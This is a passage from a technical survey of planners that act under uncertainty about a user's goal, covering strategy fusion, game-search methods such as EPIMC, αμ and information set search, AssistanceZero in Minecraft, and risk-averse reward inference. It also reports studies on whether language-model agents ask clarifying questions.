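The study also revealed a problem that averaging cannot fix. The robot sometimes got a bite's position slightly wrong, and when people tried to correct the fork's position, the robot kept moving it back. The bite's true position was not among the robot's hypotheses, so people's corrections could not lead the robot to it. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the robot should detect such cases and help less.

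#### Wrapping gifts

In a third study, 28 people tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped the same boxes. The robot had to predict which box the person would choose next and work on another. The results were mixed:

| Measure | Hindsight optimization | Predict-then-act | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 65.9 s | 60.6 s | 58.6 s |
| Robot's own working time | 64.6 s | 56.7 s | 46.4 s |

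Hindsight optimization was the slowest method because the robot kept adjusting its movements to the person's. But it caused no collisions, which the researchers defined as the robot's hand coming within 8 cm of the person's. With predict-then-act, the hands were that close 0.44% of the time. People were idle for 0.46 seconds with hindsight optimization, compared with 1.62 seconds when the robot followed a fixed order. Their ratings of the robot depended on whether there had been a collision, and the method made no significant difference beyond that.

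#### Why the researchers accepted the method

Javdani and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight optimization never seeks information, so it performs poorly when seeking information is necessary. They consider it suitable for shared control because the user provides input all the time. If two goals require different movements, the user's next joystick input helps show which one they want. The method is also fast enough to feel responsive, and earlier research suggests that people are frustrated when a machine keeps asking them questions.

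The division of work helps too. In the feeding task, the person guides the final alignment and presses the button that makes the robot spear the food. The person, who knows the goal, therefore strongly influences the choice that depends most on it.

None of these studies included a planner that could decide to ask a question. They show that averaging can be better than waiting for confidence in one goal, but they don't show how close averaging comes to the Bayes-optimal planner.

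### Averaging compared with sampling one goal

An assistant can also draw one goal at random from its belief and follow the best plan for that goal, as in Thompson sampling. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this method with QMDP, using the same language-reading assistant for both. They tested the two methods on 30 grid puzzles, in which a person needs keys to reach one of four gems, and on 25 simulated household tasks.

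In the table, precision is the share of the assistant's choices that were right, and recall is the share of the right choices that it made. The last two columns give the length of the plan and the cost of the person's own actions, relative to QMDP.

| Task and method | Precision | Recall | Plan length | Person's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, QMDP | 97% | 97% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Puzzles, sampled goal | 91% | 91% | 1.09 | 1.08 |
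| Household, QMDP | 87% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Household, sampled goal | 59% | 65% | 1.22 | 1.33 |

The difference in accuracy on the puzzles was small compared with the uncertainty in the results, but QMDP was clearly more accurate on the household tasks.

One puzzle shows why averaging can help. The person asks the assistant to unlock a red door, and there are two. The first is on the quickest route to the blue gem, which is the most likely goal, but opening it would put the green gem out of reach. The second leads to both gems. QMDP opens the second door because this avoids a large loss if the person wants the green gem. The sampling method opens the first door 66% of the time.

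In the one puzzle where the assistant inferred the wrong goal, QMDP confidently took the wrong actions. Sampling did better because it sometimes drew the right goal by chance.

QMDP assumes that the assistant will know the goal one step later. It did well even though the assistant's belief about the goal stayed fixed after the person gave the instruction. Part of the reason is that the puzzles' rules let only the person pick up a gem, so the assistant never has to make the final choice between goals. The assistant fetches keys and opens doors, and the same key or door is often useful for several gems.

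Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested a version of QMDP that kept updating its belief as the person acted. On the puzzles, it made no mistakes in choosing keys and doors. On the household tasks, precision rose to 90%, but plans became 12% longer on average. In one of these tasks, the assistant and the simulated person kept reacting to each other without making progress.

According to this research, assistants are often uncertain enough that they should ask a question. The recommended approach is to plan over beliefs.

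### Whether language-model agents ask or guess

A person using a joystick reveals their goal continuously, but someone who gives a language-model agent a written task may say nothing more until the agent finishes. If the request is unclear, the agent has to ask or guess, and several studies from 2026 tested which it does.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 computer tasks so that the goal, the context (details such as which files to use) or the constraints (rules about what the agent may do) were ambiguous or missing. They ran 20,160 trials, combining five models with four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work.

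Agents given unclear requests asked for clarification in an average of only 8.5% to 10.7% of trials with three of the harnesses, and 26.6% with the fourth. They rarely asked when the constraints were unclear.

Nobody answered the questions in these trials. To estimate what answers would have been worth, Huang and colleagues took each trial with a question and replaced its result with the same agent's average result on the complete request:

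| Request | Finished the task | Finished and kept to the constraints | Estimate with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

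Answers to the agents' questions would have helped most when the request left out the goal. Even then, the estimated success rate is less than half the rate for complete requests, because many agents never asked. The result for missing constraints is less informative about guessing, because the test penalized agents for breaking rules that the request had left out.

The estimate assumes that an agent would make full use of a complete answer. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests that avoid this assumption. Agents shop online or do simulated housework, and if an agent flags an unclear goal, the test reveals the original goal and lets the agent continue.

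In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models unclear office tasks and a tool for asking questions of a simulated user, who answered them. Each model completed 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. All three companies have since released newer models.

These results are not evidence of strategy fusion. Nothing in the studies indicates that language models choose actions by averaging optimal values, and there are other possible reasons why they do not ask. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, blame training that rewards single responses, and the differences between harnesses show that the surrounding software also matters. The models also tend to proceed on a guess, unlike the agent at the junction, which puts off the choice forever.

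The studies are more relevant to Javdani and colleagues' condition that users provide information without being asked. In these tasks the user says nothing unless the agent asks, and different interpretations of the request can require different work. A determinized planner would be poorly suited to them, whether or not current models resemble one.

Gulati and colleagues also measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They ran agents on unclear tasks and supplied the missing information at a set point, whether or not the agent had asked. On one set of tasks with missing goals, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was:

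| When the agent learned the goal | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 |
| 30% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.44 |
| 70% | 0.39 |
| Never | 0.40 |

There were few tasks, but the drop after the first tenth was large. The paper's explanation is that the goal affects nearly every later step, so an agent that starts with the wrong goal soon has a lot of work to undo. Missing input data, such as an unspecified source file, affects fewer steps, and learning about it remained useful until about halfway through.

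At the junction, waiting doesn't commit the agent to anything, so a late answer loses value only through discounting. But a working agent that expects its user to speak up needs an answer before it has done much work that depends on that answer. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the task, respectively.

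## Planners that choose without assuming the answer

The determinized planner goes wrong at the junction because it assumes it will know the truth after its next action. Several other planners delay or drop this assumption. They make one choice for each information set, so their plans cannot depend on facts the player will not have. Some of these planners come from research on games that did not apply them to uncertain objectives, so the kitchen and junction examples below go beyond the original papers.

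### Delaying the assumption

The simplest repair keeps the assumption but applies it later. Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave (2024), in *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning*, call their version Extended PIMC, or EPIMC. The user of the program sets a depth d, and the program goes through these steps:

1. It samples a possible world, such as a deal of the hidden cards.
2. It plays d random moves in that world.
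3. It estimates the result from there as if all players could see everything.
4. After many samples, it has a game tree d moves deep, with an average result at each end. It solves this tree with an algorithm that has to make the same choice in all worlds the player cannot tell apart.

With d = 1, this is ordinary PIMC.

The junction shows how much delay a planner may need. Suppose the agent cannot ask about its goal. A planner with depth d assumes that the agent will learn the goal after d steps, so its best plan is to wait at the junction until then and take the correct exit. Discounting reduces the reward from 1 to 0.95ᵈ by that time. Moving to the junction and waiting there have the same estimated value, since each takes one step and leaves the agent at the junction.

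| Depth d | Estimated value of moving or waiting | Choice at the start (safe reward 0.7) | Choice at the junction (a guess is worth 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | moves | waits |
| 6 | 0.735 | moves | waits |
| 7 | 0.698 | takes the safe reward | waits |
| 13 | 0.513 | takes the safe reward | waits |
| 14 | 0.488 | takes the safe reward | guesses |

An agent with a depth of 6 or less moves to the junction, waits forever and earns 0, like the determinized planner. At d = 7 or more, it takes the safe reward, which is the best it can do without asking. The last column matters when moving to the junction is the right choice. If the safe reward were only 0.4, for example, the agent would need a depth of 14 to earn anything.

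The required depth grows as the agent cares more about the future. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would need d = 36 to take the safe reward and d = 69 to stop waiting. If it can ask, however, d = 3 is enough for it to choose asking over waiting, because waiting is then worth about 0.857 and asking is worth 0.90. At d = 2, waiting is still worth 0.0025 more than asking, which is the margin left by Krale and colleagues' two-step delay.

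Arjonilla and colleagues measure strategy fusion by counting the information sets in which a plan makes different choices in different worlds. They prove that increasing the depth never raises this count, and that in any game with a limited number of moves, some depth reduces it to zero. The junction has no limit on moves, so however large d is, infinitely many later steps remain at which the plan depends on the goal. A lower count also doesn't guarantee a better decision, since the agent behaves the same way from d = 1 to d = 6.

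Greater depth also takes more computation. If each step offers A actions, a full tree of depth d has Aᵈ paths, so EPIMC explores one random path per sample. At the junction, with two exits and the option to wait, only about one random path in 4.8 million would consist of 14 waits. A program could easily list every path in such a small problem, but not in a large one.

EPIMC played 500 games at each setting against PIMC, which had one second per move. In a small version of Dark Chess, where players see only the enemy pieces they can reach, EPIMC with 100 seconds per move won about 80% of games at depth 3 and 65% at depth 2. At depth 1, where EPIMC is identical to PIMC, it won 45%, so having 100 times as long per move did not help by itself. With 1,000 seconds, EPIMC at depth 3 won nearly every game of Dark Chess and Dark Hex, a board game with hidden pieces. Depth made no difference in Battleship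 or a simple card game, in which both players see most of what happens.

These gains may not all come from reducing strategy fusion. To save time, Arjonilla and colleagues mostly estimated results by playing random moves to the end of the game instead of solving it. Random moves don't depend on hidden facts, so they don't cause strategy fusion, and the deeper program may have done better simply because it searched further ahead. EPIMC also doesn't address non-locality. Arjonilla and colleagues suggest adding a system that infers hidden facts from the opponent's moves.

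### Keeping a result for every world

The αμ search that Cazenave and Ventos designed for bridge also delays the assumption that all the cards are visible. It searches M of the player's own moves before handing over to a solver that makes this assumption. With M = 1, αμ is again PIMC. But αμ also deals with non-locality, by comparing complete plans before it averages over worlds.

For each plan, αμ records a list with one result per world. In a game with three worlds, [0 1 1] means that the plan loses in world 1 and wins in the other two. One list dominates another if it is at least as good in every world. The search discards dominated lists and keeps the rest, which form a Pareto front.

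It combines these fronts in two ways:

- When the player moves, the player can choose any available plan, so the search pools the fronts of all the moves.
- When an informed opponent moves, the search takes one list from the front of each of the opponent's moves and keeps the lowest result in each world. It does this for every possible combination of lists.

This solves the earlier three-world example, in which the opponent can send play to either of two positions. The player's two moves at the first position have the results [1 0 0] and [0 1 1], and the best result at the second is [1 0 0]. Combining [0 1 1] with the second position's result gives [0 0 0], a loss in every world, while combining [1 0 0] with it gives [1 0 0], a win in one world of three. A program that averaged at the first position would have kept only [0 1 1] and missed the better plan.

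The search removes both faults if it continues to the end of the game and includes every possible world, and if the opponents really see all the cards. Payoff-reduction minimaxing, the older method of Frank and colleagues, only approximates this result.

#### What it gains in bridge

Cazenave and Ventos tested αμ as declarer on 500 deals at each setting. All were contracts to take at least nine tricks without trumps, and PIMC had a 30% to 70% chance of success on each deal. The table shows how often the declarer made the contract:

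| Cards in play | Sampled worlds | M = 1 (PIMC) | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 20 | 60.2% | 63.0% | 62.0% |
| 52 | 40 | 62.4% | 62.4% | 63.2% |
| 36 | 20 | 46.4% | 47.8% | 48.2% |

The largest gain is 14 deals out of 500, and luck could account for much of it. PIMC gained 11 deals from doubling the number of sampled worlds. With M = 3 and 20 worlds, αμ chose a different card than PIMC did in only about 2% of its decisions. It averaged 1.2 seconds per move, compared with 0.1 for PIMC, and would have taken almost 19 without shortcuts that skip hopeless branches and reuse earlier results.

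#### Replacing the opponent with a user

In an assistance game, the informed player wants the robot to succeed, so when that player moves, the search should keep the highest result in each world, not the lowest.

In the kitchen handover game, for example, each option has a pair of rewards, the first if the user wants soup and the second if they want curry. A user who can cook soup gets [1 −1] by cooking it alone. Handing over gives [0.9 −1.1] if the robot plans to make soup after a handover, and [−1.1 0.9] if it plans to make curry.

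If we take the higher result in each position, the soup plan gives [1 −1], which averages 0, and the curry plan gives [1 0.9], which averages 0.95, so the robot should plan to make curry. The search accounts for the option the user will decline without a separate rule for interpreting a handover.

For a user who burns soup, the same calculation selects a plan that uses the bell: "make soup after a silent handover and curry after a ring". This plan gives [0.9 0.85], and its average of 0.875 is the highest of any plan. Malik and colleagues' faster method for assistance games also compares complete sets of responses. The calculation assumes that the user knows the robot's plan and responds perfectly to it.

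The main problem is the number of lists. If the user has three actions and each leads to a front of ten lists, the planner has to check 1,000 combinations. Rewards that can take many values also make dominated lists rarer than in bridge, where each entry is a win or a loss. This approach could suit a robot with a few possible goals, but it couldn't handle a very large number.

### One search tree for every guess

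A planner can also choose without assuming that it will ever see the hidden facts. *Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse, 2012) takes this approach. Its method builds on Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by playing many simulated games.

The usual determinized version samples several worlds and grows a separate tree for each. Information set search grows a single tree, in which each node stands for an information set. It repeats these steps thousands of times:

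1. It samples a world that fits what the player knows.
2. It moves down the tree using only moves that are legal in that world. At each node, it picks the move a with the highest V(a) + C√(log N / n(a)).
3. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a node and plays random moves to the end of the game.
4. It updates the averages of all the moves it made inside the tree.

V(a) is the move's average result so far, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the number of times it was available. The first term is larger for moves that have done well, and the second is larger for moves the search has rarely tried. The constant C sets the balance between them. When the search ends, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

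Every sampled world contributes to the same averages, so the program cannot use different moves in different worlds. Cowling and colleagues confirm this with a version of Long and colleagues' two-world tree. The value of the risky branch approaches 0, and the program chooses the safe branch.

The same happens at the junction if the agent cannot ask. Half the simulations sample goal A and half sample goal B, so both exits average 0.5. Waiting averages at most 0.475, since the agent learns nothing by it. The agent takes the safe reward at the start, and the designer does not have to set a depth.

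#### Results in three games

In the board game *Lord of the Rings: The Confrontation*, players hide the identities of their pieces. Information set search beat determinized search at this game, by a wide margin when playing one side and by about 4 percentage points when playing the other. Part of its advantage came from putting all its simulations into one tree, which let it look further ahead. It also won 30 of 64 games against people with intermediate or expert skill.

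In Dou Di Zhu, a Chinese card game, information set search did no better overall than determinized search. Over 5,000 deals, information set search won 42.3% of games, the determinized version won 43.6%, and a program that could see the hidden cards won 56.5%. In the 1,421 deals where seeing the hidden cards was a clear advantage, information set search did better than the determinized version, as one would expect if it suffers less from strategy fusion.

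Its advantage disappeared in the other deals, probably because the tree became too wide. In a typical deal, the opponents have about 88 possible opening plays between them, but 1,000 sampled deals contain about 1,500 different ones. The program spent much of its time adding new moves near the top of the tree.

An uncertain objective should not cause this problem. A robot can fry onions whichever dish its user wants, so sampling another goal does not give it any new actions.

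The third game was a form of tic-tac-toe on a four-by-four board in which players could not see each other's marks. With little time per move, the version of information set search with a separate tree for each player was slightly stronger than the determinized program, but it became weaker with more than 1.5 seconds per move. It assumed that the opponent knew the current position, so it often evaluated the game as lost and played at random.

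Simulations also take two to four times as long as in the determinized version. In the *Lord of the Rings* game, information set search was slightly weaker when both programs had one second per move, and clearly stronger when they had at least three.

#### The other player's knowledge

Cowling and colleagues do not try to solve non-locality. Their program treats all worlds that fit the rules as equally likely, even if an opponent would have avoided some of them. They list improving the program's beliefs about the hidden facts as future work.

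They also note that the method suits games in which only one side lacks information. An assistance game is one of these, but the basic version of the method would need a change. It keeps one average for each of the other player's moves across all sampled worlds. In the kitchen, a simulated user who wanted soup would therefore act just like one who wanted curry, and the robot could learn nothing about the user's goal from what either did. The program would have to keep separate averages for each goal, or use a fixed model of how the user behaves under each.

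### Searching with a pool of possible goals

POMCP, which Silver and Veness introduced in 2010, uses a similar search for a single agent in a POMDP. As Goodman describes it, POMCP represents the agent's belief as a pool of possible hidden states, called particles. Each simulation takes one particle and follows it down a tree of actions and observations. Every node keeps the particles that reached it. After the agent acts and observes the result, the particles at the matching node become its new belief.

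The method avoids strategy fusion because the agent's choices depend only on what it has done and observed. Asking at the junction splits the particles into a group with goal A and a group with goal B, so the program can choose a different exit for each, while waiting leaves them mixed. With enough simulations, the estimates approach the real values of 0.90 for asking and 0.855 for waiting, so the agent asks.

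The particles also carry the evidence that non-locality requires. If the user in the handover game can cook soup and errs 5% of the time, a pool that starts with 500 particles for each dish will have about 25 soup particles and 475 curry particles left after a handover. Curry then makes up about 95% of the pool, which matches the probability that Bayes' rule gave earlier.

However, a fixed goal that is missing from the pool of particles never appears there by itself, whereas a robot that loses track of a moving object can find it again as the simulated object moves. If there are far more possible goals than particles, the true goal will almost certainly be missing from the start, so the program needs another way to represent what the user might want.

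### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues solve this problem with a neural network that predicts the goal. Their program, AssistanceZero, helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see a plan of the finished house. The assistant can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, but it cannot ask questions in words.

The building area is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten kinds of block, including air, so there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns a reward of 1, and doing so incorrectly earns −1. The person and the assistant share the total reward.

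#### How the search works

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself. AlphaZero searches ahead with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates how good a position is. It also needs to know the rules and the result of each move. An assistant does not know which blocks are correct or what the person will do next, so AssistanceZero's network makes four predictions from the history h of states and actions so far:

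- which action the assistant should take
- how much reward the team will earn from here
- which goals are likely
- what the person will do next.

Each node in the search tree stands for a history. The program picks the assistant's action a with the highest

Q(h, a) + c π(a | h) √(total visits to h) / (1 + visits to a)

Here Q is the average value of the action in earlier simulations, π is the network's preference for it, and c controls how much the program explores. The program then samples an action for the person, adds both actions to the history to get h′, and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted goals:

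R̂ = Σ p(θ | h′) R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

The formula for choosing an action does not contain θ. According to the paper's appendix, the search keeps one set of values per history, so it makes one choice for all the goals that fit that history.

AssistanceZero averages rewards in this way, but unlike the reward-averaging planner, it accounts for future learning by updating the goal probabilities after each simulated action by the person. If its predictions were exact and it searched long enough, it would be planning over beliefs.

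AssistanceZero also avoids EPIMC's problem of choosing a depth. At the end of its search tree, EPIMC estimates what an informed player would achieve. AssistanceZero's network learns to estimate future reward from episodes in which the assistant had to act without seeing the goal, so its estimates include the loss from not knowing the goal.

The enormous number of goals is manageable because each block contributes to the reward separately. The network only has to give probabilities for ten kinds of block in each of 1,100 cells, which is 11,000 numbers. If it gives a 70% chance that an empty cell should contain stone, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. A task in which the value of one part depended on many others would be harder to break down.

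#### Results with a simulated person

In the first tests, a model trained to imitate people played the part of the person. Each result is an average over 1,000 attempts to build houses that the assistant had not seen in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
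| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy based on the rewards it earns, without planning ahead. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

The last row shows that the trained assistant did just as well when it stopped searching and followed the network's suggestions, because the network had learned during training to imitate the choices that search produced. A planner that accounts for its own uncertainty can therefore need very little computation once it is trained, even though training takes a lot.

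The assistant needs memory because it has to work out what the person wants from what they have done. In a separate test, a version of the network without memory saw its share of the building fall from 25% to about −1%, meaning that it did slightly more harm than good.

These results do not show how much the assistant gained by avoiding strategy fusion, because the experiments did not include a planner that averaged optimal values. PPO also makes one choice per history, so strategy fusion cannot explain PPO's failure. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute that failure to the difficulty of learning from very noisy rewards to predict the goal and act on the prediction at the same time.

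#### Results with real people

The assistant also has to work with people who behave differently from its model. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of a person, using recordings of five people building houses. Models that assumed people were nearly optimal predicted their actions poorly and built much faster than they did, while models that only imitated people predicted their actions well but built too slowly. A combination of imitation and search matched people most closely overall and produced the best assistants. With this model simulating the person, the assistant cut the number of building actions from 245 to 179.

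Sixteen people then each built a house once for practice and four more times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. The order of the four conditions varied. People needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 4.0 for the expert and 1.7 for the imitator.

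Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. If it had built several wrong blocks and the person broke one or two, it often broke the rest. Handling non-locality requires this kind of inference. But the assistant learned to do this from a fixed model of people, so the study does not show how well it would work with users who deliberately change their behavior to teach it.

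### Two results from 2026

Two papers from July 2026 approach assistance games more theoretically.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac keep the assumption that the robot will soon know the goal, but their program first checks the two conditions under which one round of reasoning is enough: every goal has its own signal, and signaling carries no penalty. If both hold, the program returns an optimal plan. Otherwise, it reports that the shortcut does not apply.

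The check is fast because its running time grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions for each partner. But the method can work only if the person has at least as many actions as there are goals. The Minecraft game has just over 20,000 actions and more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, so no single action could identify the house.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* concerns a person and an assistant who interact over many rounds. The assistant's policy gives the same response to a given human action whatever preference led to it, so it cannot commit strategy fusion. Even with this restriction, just four preferences and four actions for each partner give 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 possible pairs of policies.

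The paper gives the first efficient learning methods for this problem that come with a guarantee. Over time, the pair earns on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Any average shortfall per round below that level halves roughly every time the number of rounds increases 16-fold. If the partners agree in advance on how to translate sequences of human actions into assistant policies, a fourfold increase is enough to halve it.

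No efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage for all such games unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. This limit applies to the hardest games, and a program can do better when a task has helpful structure, such as the block-by-block rewards in Minecraft. The guarantee also requires the assistant to see the reward after every round, which the kitchen robot cannot do.

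## Planners that guard against the worst hypothesis

The planners described so far judge a plan by its average result. A designer who fears serious mistakes may want a planner that gives more weight to the hypotheses under which a plan does badly. This caution does not by itself cure strategy fusion, which makes an agent too optimistic, because a cautious planner can still assume that it will soon know its objective.

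### Caution alone does not stop the waiting

The junction shows this, in a comparison worked out here and not taken from the literature. Suppose the agent cannot ask about its goal. A cautious designer could keep the determinized planner's optimal values and replace the average over hypotheses with the minimum. The optimal value of the junction is 1 if the goal is A and 1 if it is B, so the worst of the two is also 1. Moving there is worth 0.95, which beats the safe 0.7, and the agent moves. At the junction it compares these values:

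| Action | If the goal is A | If the goal is B | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Exit B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wait | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A planner that guards against the worst hypothesis waits forever and earns 0, just like the determinized planner. A planner that subtracted a penalty for variance would also wait, because the value of waiting does not vary, which makes waiting look free of risk.

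Caution can also make the fault worse. The averaging planner leaves once it is more than 95% sure of its goal, while the worst-case planner keeps waiting as long as the other goal has any probability. If each step of waiting carried a penalty of 0.90, the averaging planner would guess immediately. The worst-case planner would value waiting at 0.05 and each exit at 0, so it would keep waiting, for a total discounted loss of 18.

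The remedy is to apply the worst case to whole plans that the agent could really follow. If it tosses a coin at the junction, it earns 0.5 on average under either goal, and no plan guarantees more. Moving there is then worth 0.475, so the agent takes the safe 0.7. As with averages, the order of the operations matters:

max over plans of (min over θ of V) ≤ min over θ of (max over plans of V)

If the agent cannot ask, the possible combinations lead to these results:

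| What the planner assumes | Averages over the goals | Takes the worst goal |
|---|---|---|
| It will know the goal after its next action | moves, waits, earns 0 | moves, waits, earns 0 |
| It will know only what it really learns | takes 0.7 | takes 0.7 |

Caution does change the choice in other cases. If the agent is 90% sure of goal A, moving to the junction and leaving by exit A earns 0.855 on average. A planner that maximizes the average does this, while one that guards against the worst goal still takes 0.7. But if the agent can ask, both planners ask, because asking earns 0.855 whichever goal is true.

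Bridge programs that use PIMC already combine caution with strategy fusion, since their solvers assume perfect opponents.

### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' inverse reward design, which treats a designer's reward function as evidence about the true one, relies on cautious planning. In their model, a reward function is a list of weights w, one for each feature of the robot's path, such as the number of steps on grass. The designer writes down weights w̃, and the probability of that choice is

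P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average feature count of the behavior that w̃ produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. If the training environment has no lava, the lava count in φ̃ is 0, so the designer's choice provides no evidence about the weight for lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a planner using only the mean reward weights would ignore the robot's uncertainty about its objective. Their robot instead samples several sets of weights from its belief and looks for the path with the best worst case across them. It avoids strategy fusion because it evaluates each path against all the sampled weights, but it cannot plan for learning more along the way.

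#### Worst case per path or per step

The robot can choose the worst weights once for the whole path or separately at every step. Suppose a path crosses one red tile and one blue tile. Under one hypothesis red is worth −1 and blue is worth +1, and under the other the values are reversed. The path totals 0 under both hypotheses, so the whole-path method scores it 0. The per-step method scores each tile −1, for a total of −2, although no single hypothesis makes both tiles bad.

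The per-step method is therefore more pessimistic than the robot's uncertainty justifies, but it worked substantially better in a preliminary comparison. The researchers suspect this was because their samples were limited. The per-step method can rely on different sampled weights to penalize different kinds of dangerous terrain, whereas the whole-path method needs one sample that penalizes all of them.

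#### The need for a reference point

A worst-case planner's choice can also depend on where the designer sets the arbitrary zero point under each hypothesis, a problem that averaging avoids. Suppose action 1 is better than action 2 by 10 under one hypothesis and worse by 1 under another. If the designer scores action 2 as 0 under both, the worst case for action 1 is −1, so the robot picks action 2. If the designer instead scores action 1 as 0 under both, the worst case for action 2 is −10, so the robot picks action 1. The difference between the actions under each hypothesis is the same in both scorings.

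The robot therefore has to measure rewards relative to a reference point. If the reference is its starting state, the robot tends to stay put when it is very uncertain. If the reference is its average experience in training, it tends to look for paths like those it would have taken in training. The training reference did best in the preliminary comparison, probably because the test maps usually offered such a path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

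#### The lava experiments

The main experiments put the robot in a grid with dirt, grass and a target. Lava covered 5% of the test maps and none of the training map. The researchers counted how often the robot entered lava and compared this with the count for a robot that took the designer's reward literally.

In the simplest version, the robot had a feature that identified lava, but the designer's reward did not penalize lava. In another version, the robot had two sensors that agreed in training. In the test, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The cautious robot entered lava less often in both versions, and in the two-sensor version it headed for the target that both sensors identified.

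The harder versions had no lava feature. For each cell, the robot saw 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. When the designer's reward was a linear function of these numbers, the results were about as good as in the simple versions. All methods did much worse when a classifier first labeled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mislabel lava as a target.

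These tests measure only the benefit of caution, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids potentially good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

#### Adding questions

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) added such questions. The agent works through batches of grid maps. For each batch, the method selects a small set of candidate reward functions that should be informative, and a simulated person picks the one that leads to the best behavior on each map. The agent then updates its belief. Because the questions come on a schedule, the planner does not have to work out when asking is worthwhile.

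Liampas compared a worst-case planner that used 10 or 100 sampled reward functions with one that subtracted a multiple of the variance from the average reward. A small variance penalty gave the best balance of reward and certainty. While the agent was still unsure, even this planner kept to very safe routes and earned much less than it could have. The shortfall disappeared almost as soon as the questions had identified the true reward function.

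The paper calls the main weakness "blindness to success", meaning that the agent may ignore its task and stay where it is certain of the reward. With a large enough penalty, it could even prefer an action known to be harmful over a good one with an uncertain reward.

### Between the average and the worst case

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the designer choose how cautious the agent should be. Their method, BROIL, looks for the policy with the highest

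λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × (conditional value at risk)

The return is the policy's expected total reward under a given hypothesis. The conditional value at risk is the average return over the worst part of the belief, for example the worst 5%. With λ = 1, BROIL is the reward-averaging planner. With λ = 0, it maximizes the average return over the bad cases rather than the return under the single worst hypothesis.

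To see the effect of λ, suppose the kitchen robot's user never speaks and an omelette earns 5.5 instead of 7. After discounting, the soup plan earns 9 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 5.4. The omelette plan always earns 4.95. Over the worst 10% of the robot's belief, the conditional value at risk is 0 for soup and 4.95 for an omelette. The robot fries onions for soup only if λ is above about 0.92.

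Brown and colleagues show that linear programming can find the best policy efficiently. Solving problems with thousands of states took a few hundred seconds on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to problems with continuous states and actions, where the agent does not know how its actions affect the world.

One test involves a factory with aging machines. Replacing parts is expensive, while doing nothing usually costs little but occasionally a great deal, especially with old machines. A planner that optimizes only for the average never replaces anything. One that optimizes only for the worst 1% sometimes replaces parts at the middle two of four ages and always does at the oldest. Settings between these two give up a little average return for a large reduction in risk.

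In another test, the agent watches someone cross a grid while keeping to white cells. It must then find its own way from a corner where the demonstration does not help, without knowing how bad the red cells are. The cautious choice again depends on the reference point. If BROIL compares its return with the demonstrator's, it avoids red cells because the demonstrator never took that risk. If it considers only its own total return, it takes a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells may also carry a penalty and a longer route would cross many of them.

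Both versions did better across the agent's belief than two earlier methods, one that planned for the worst case and one that ignored risk. Brown and colleagues argue that pure worst-case planning can produce absurd behavior, such as an autonomous car that never merges onto a busy highway. They want a car to treat an unknown object in the road as a hazard, but see less need for a vacuum robot to avoid an unfamiliar floor pattern.

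BROIL avoids strategy fusion because it evaluates a single policy under all the reward functions. But it does not update its belief while the agent acts, so it assigns no value to learning. At the junction, it would take the safe reward of 0.7 even if asking could raise the guaranteed reward to 0.855.

### Pessimism about learned and imperfect rewards

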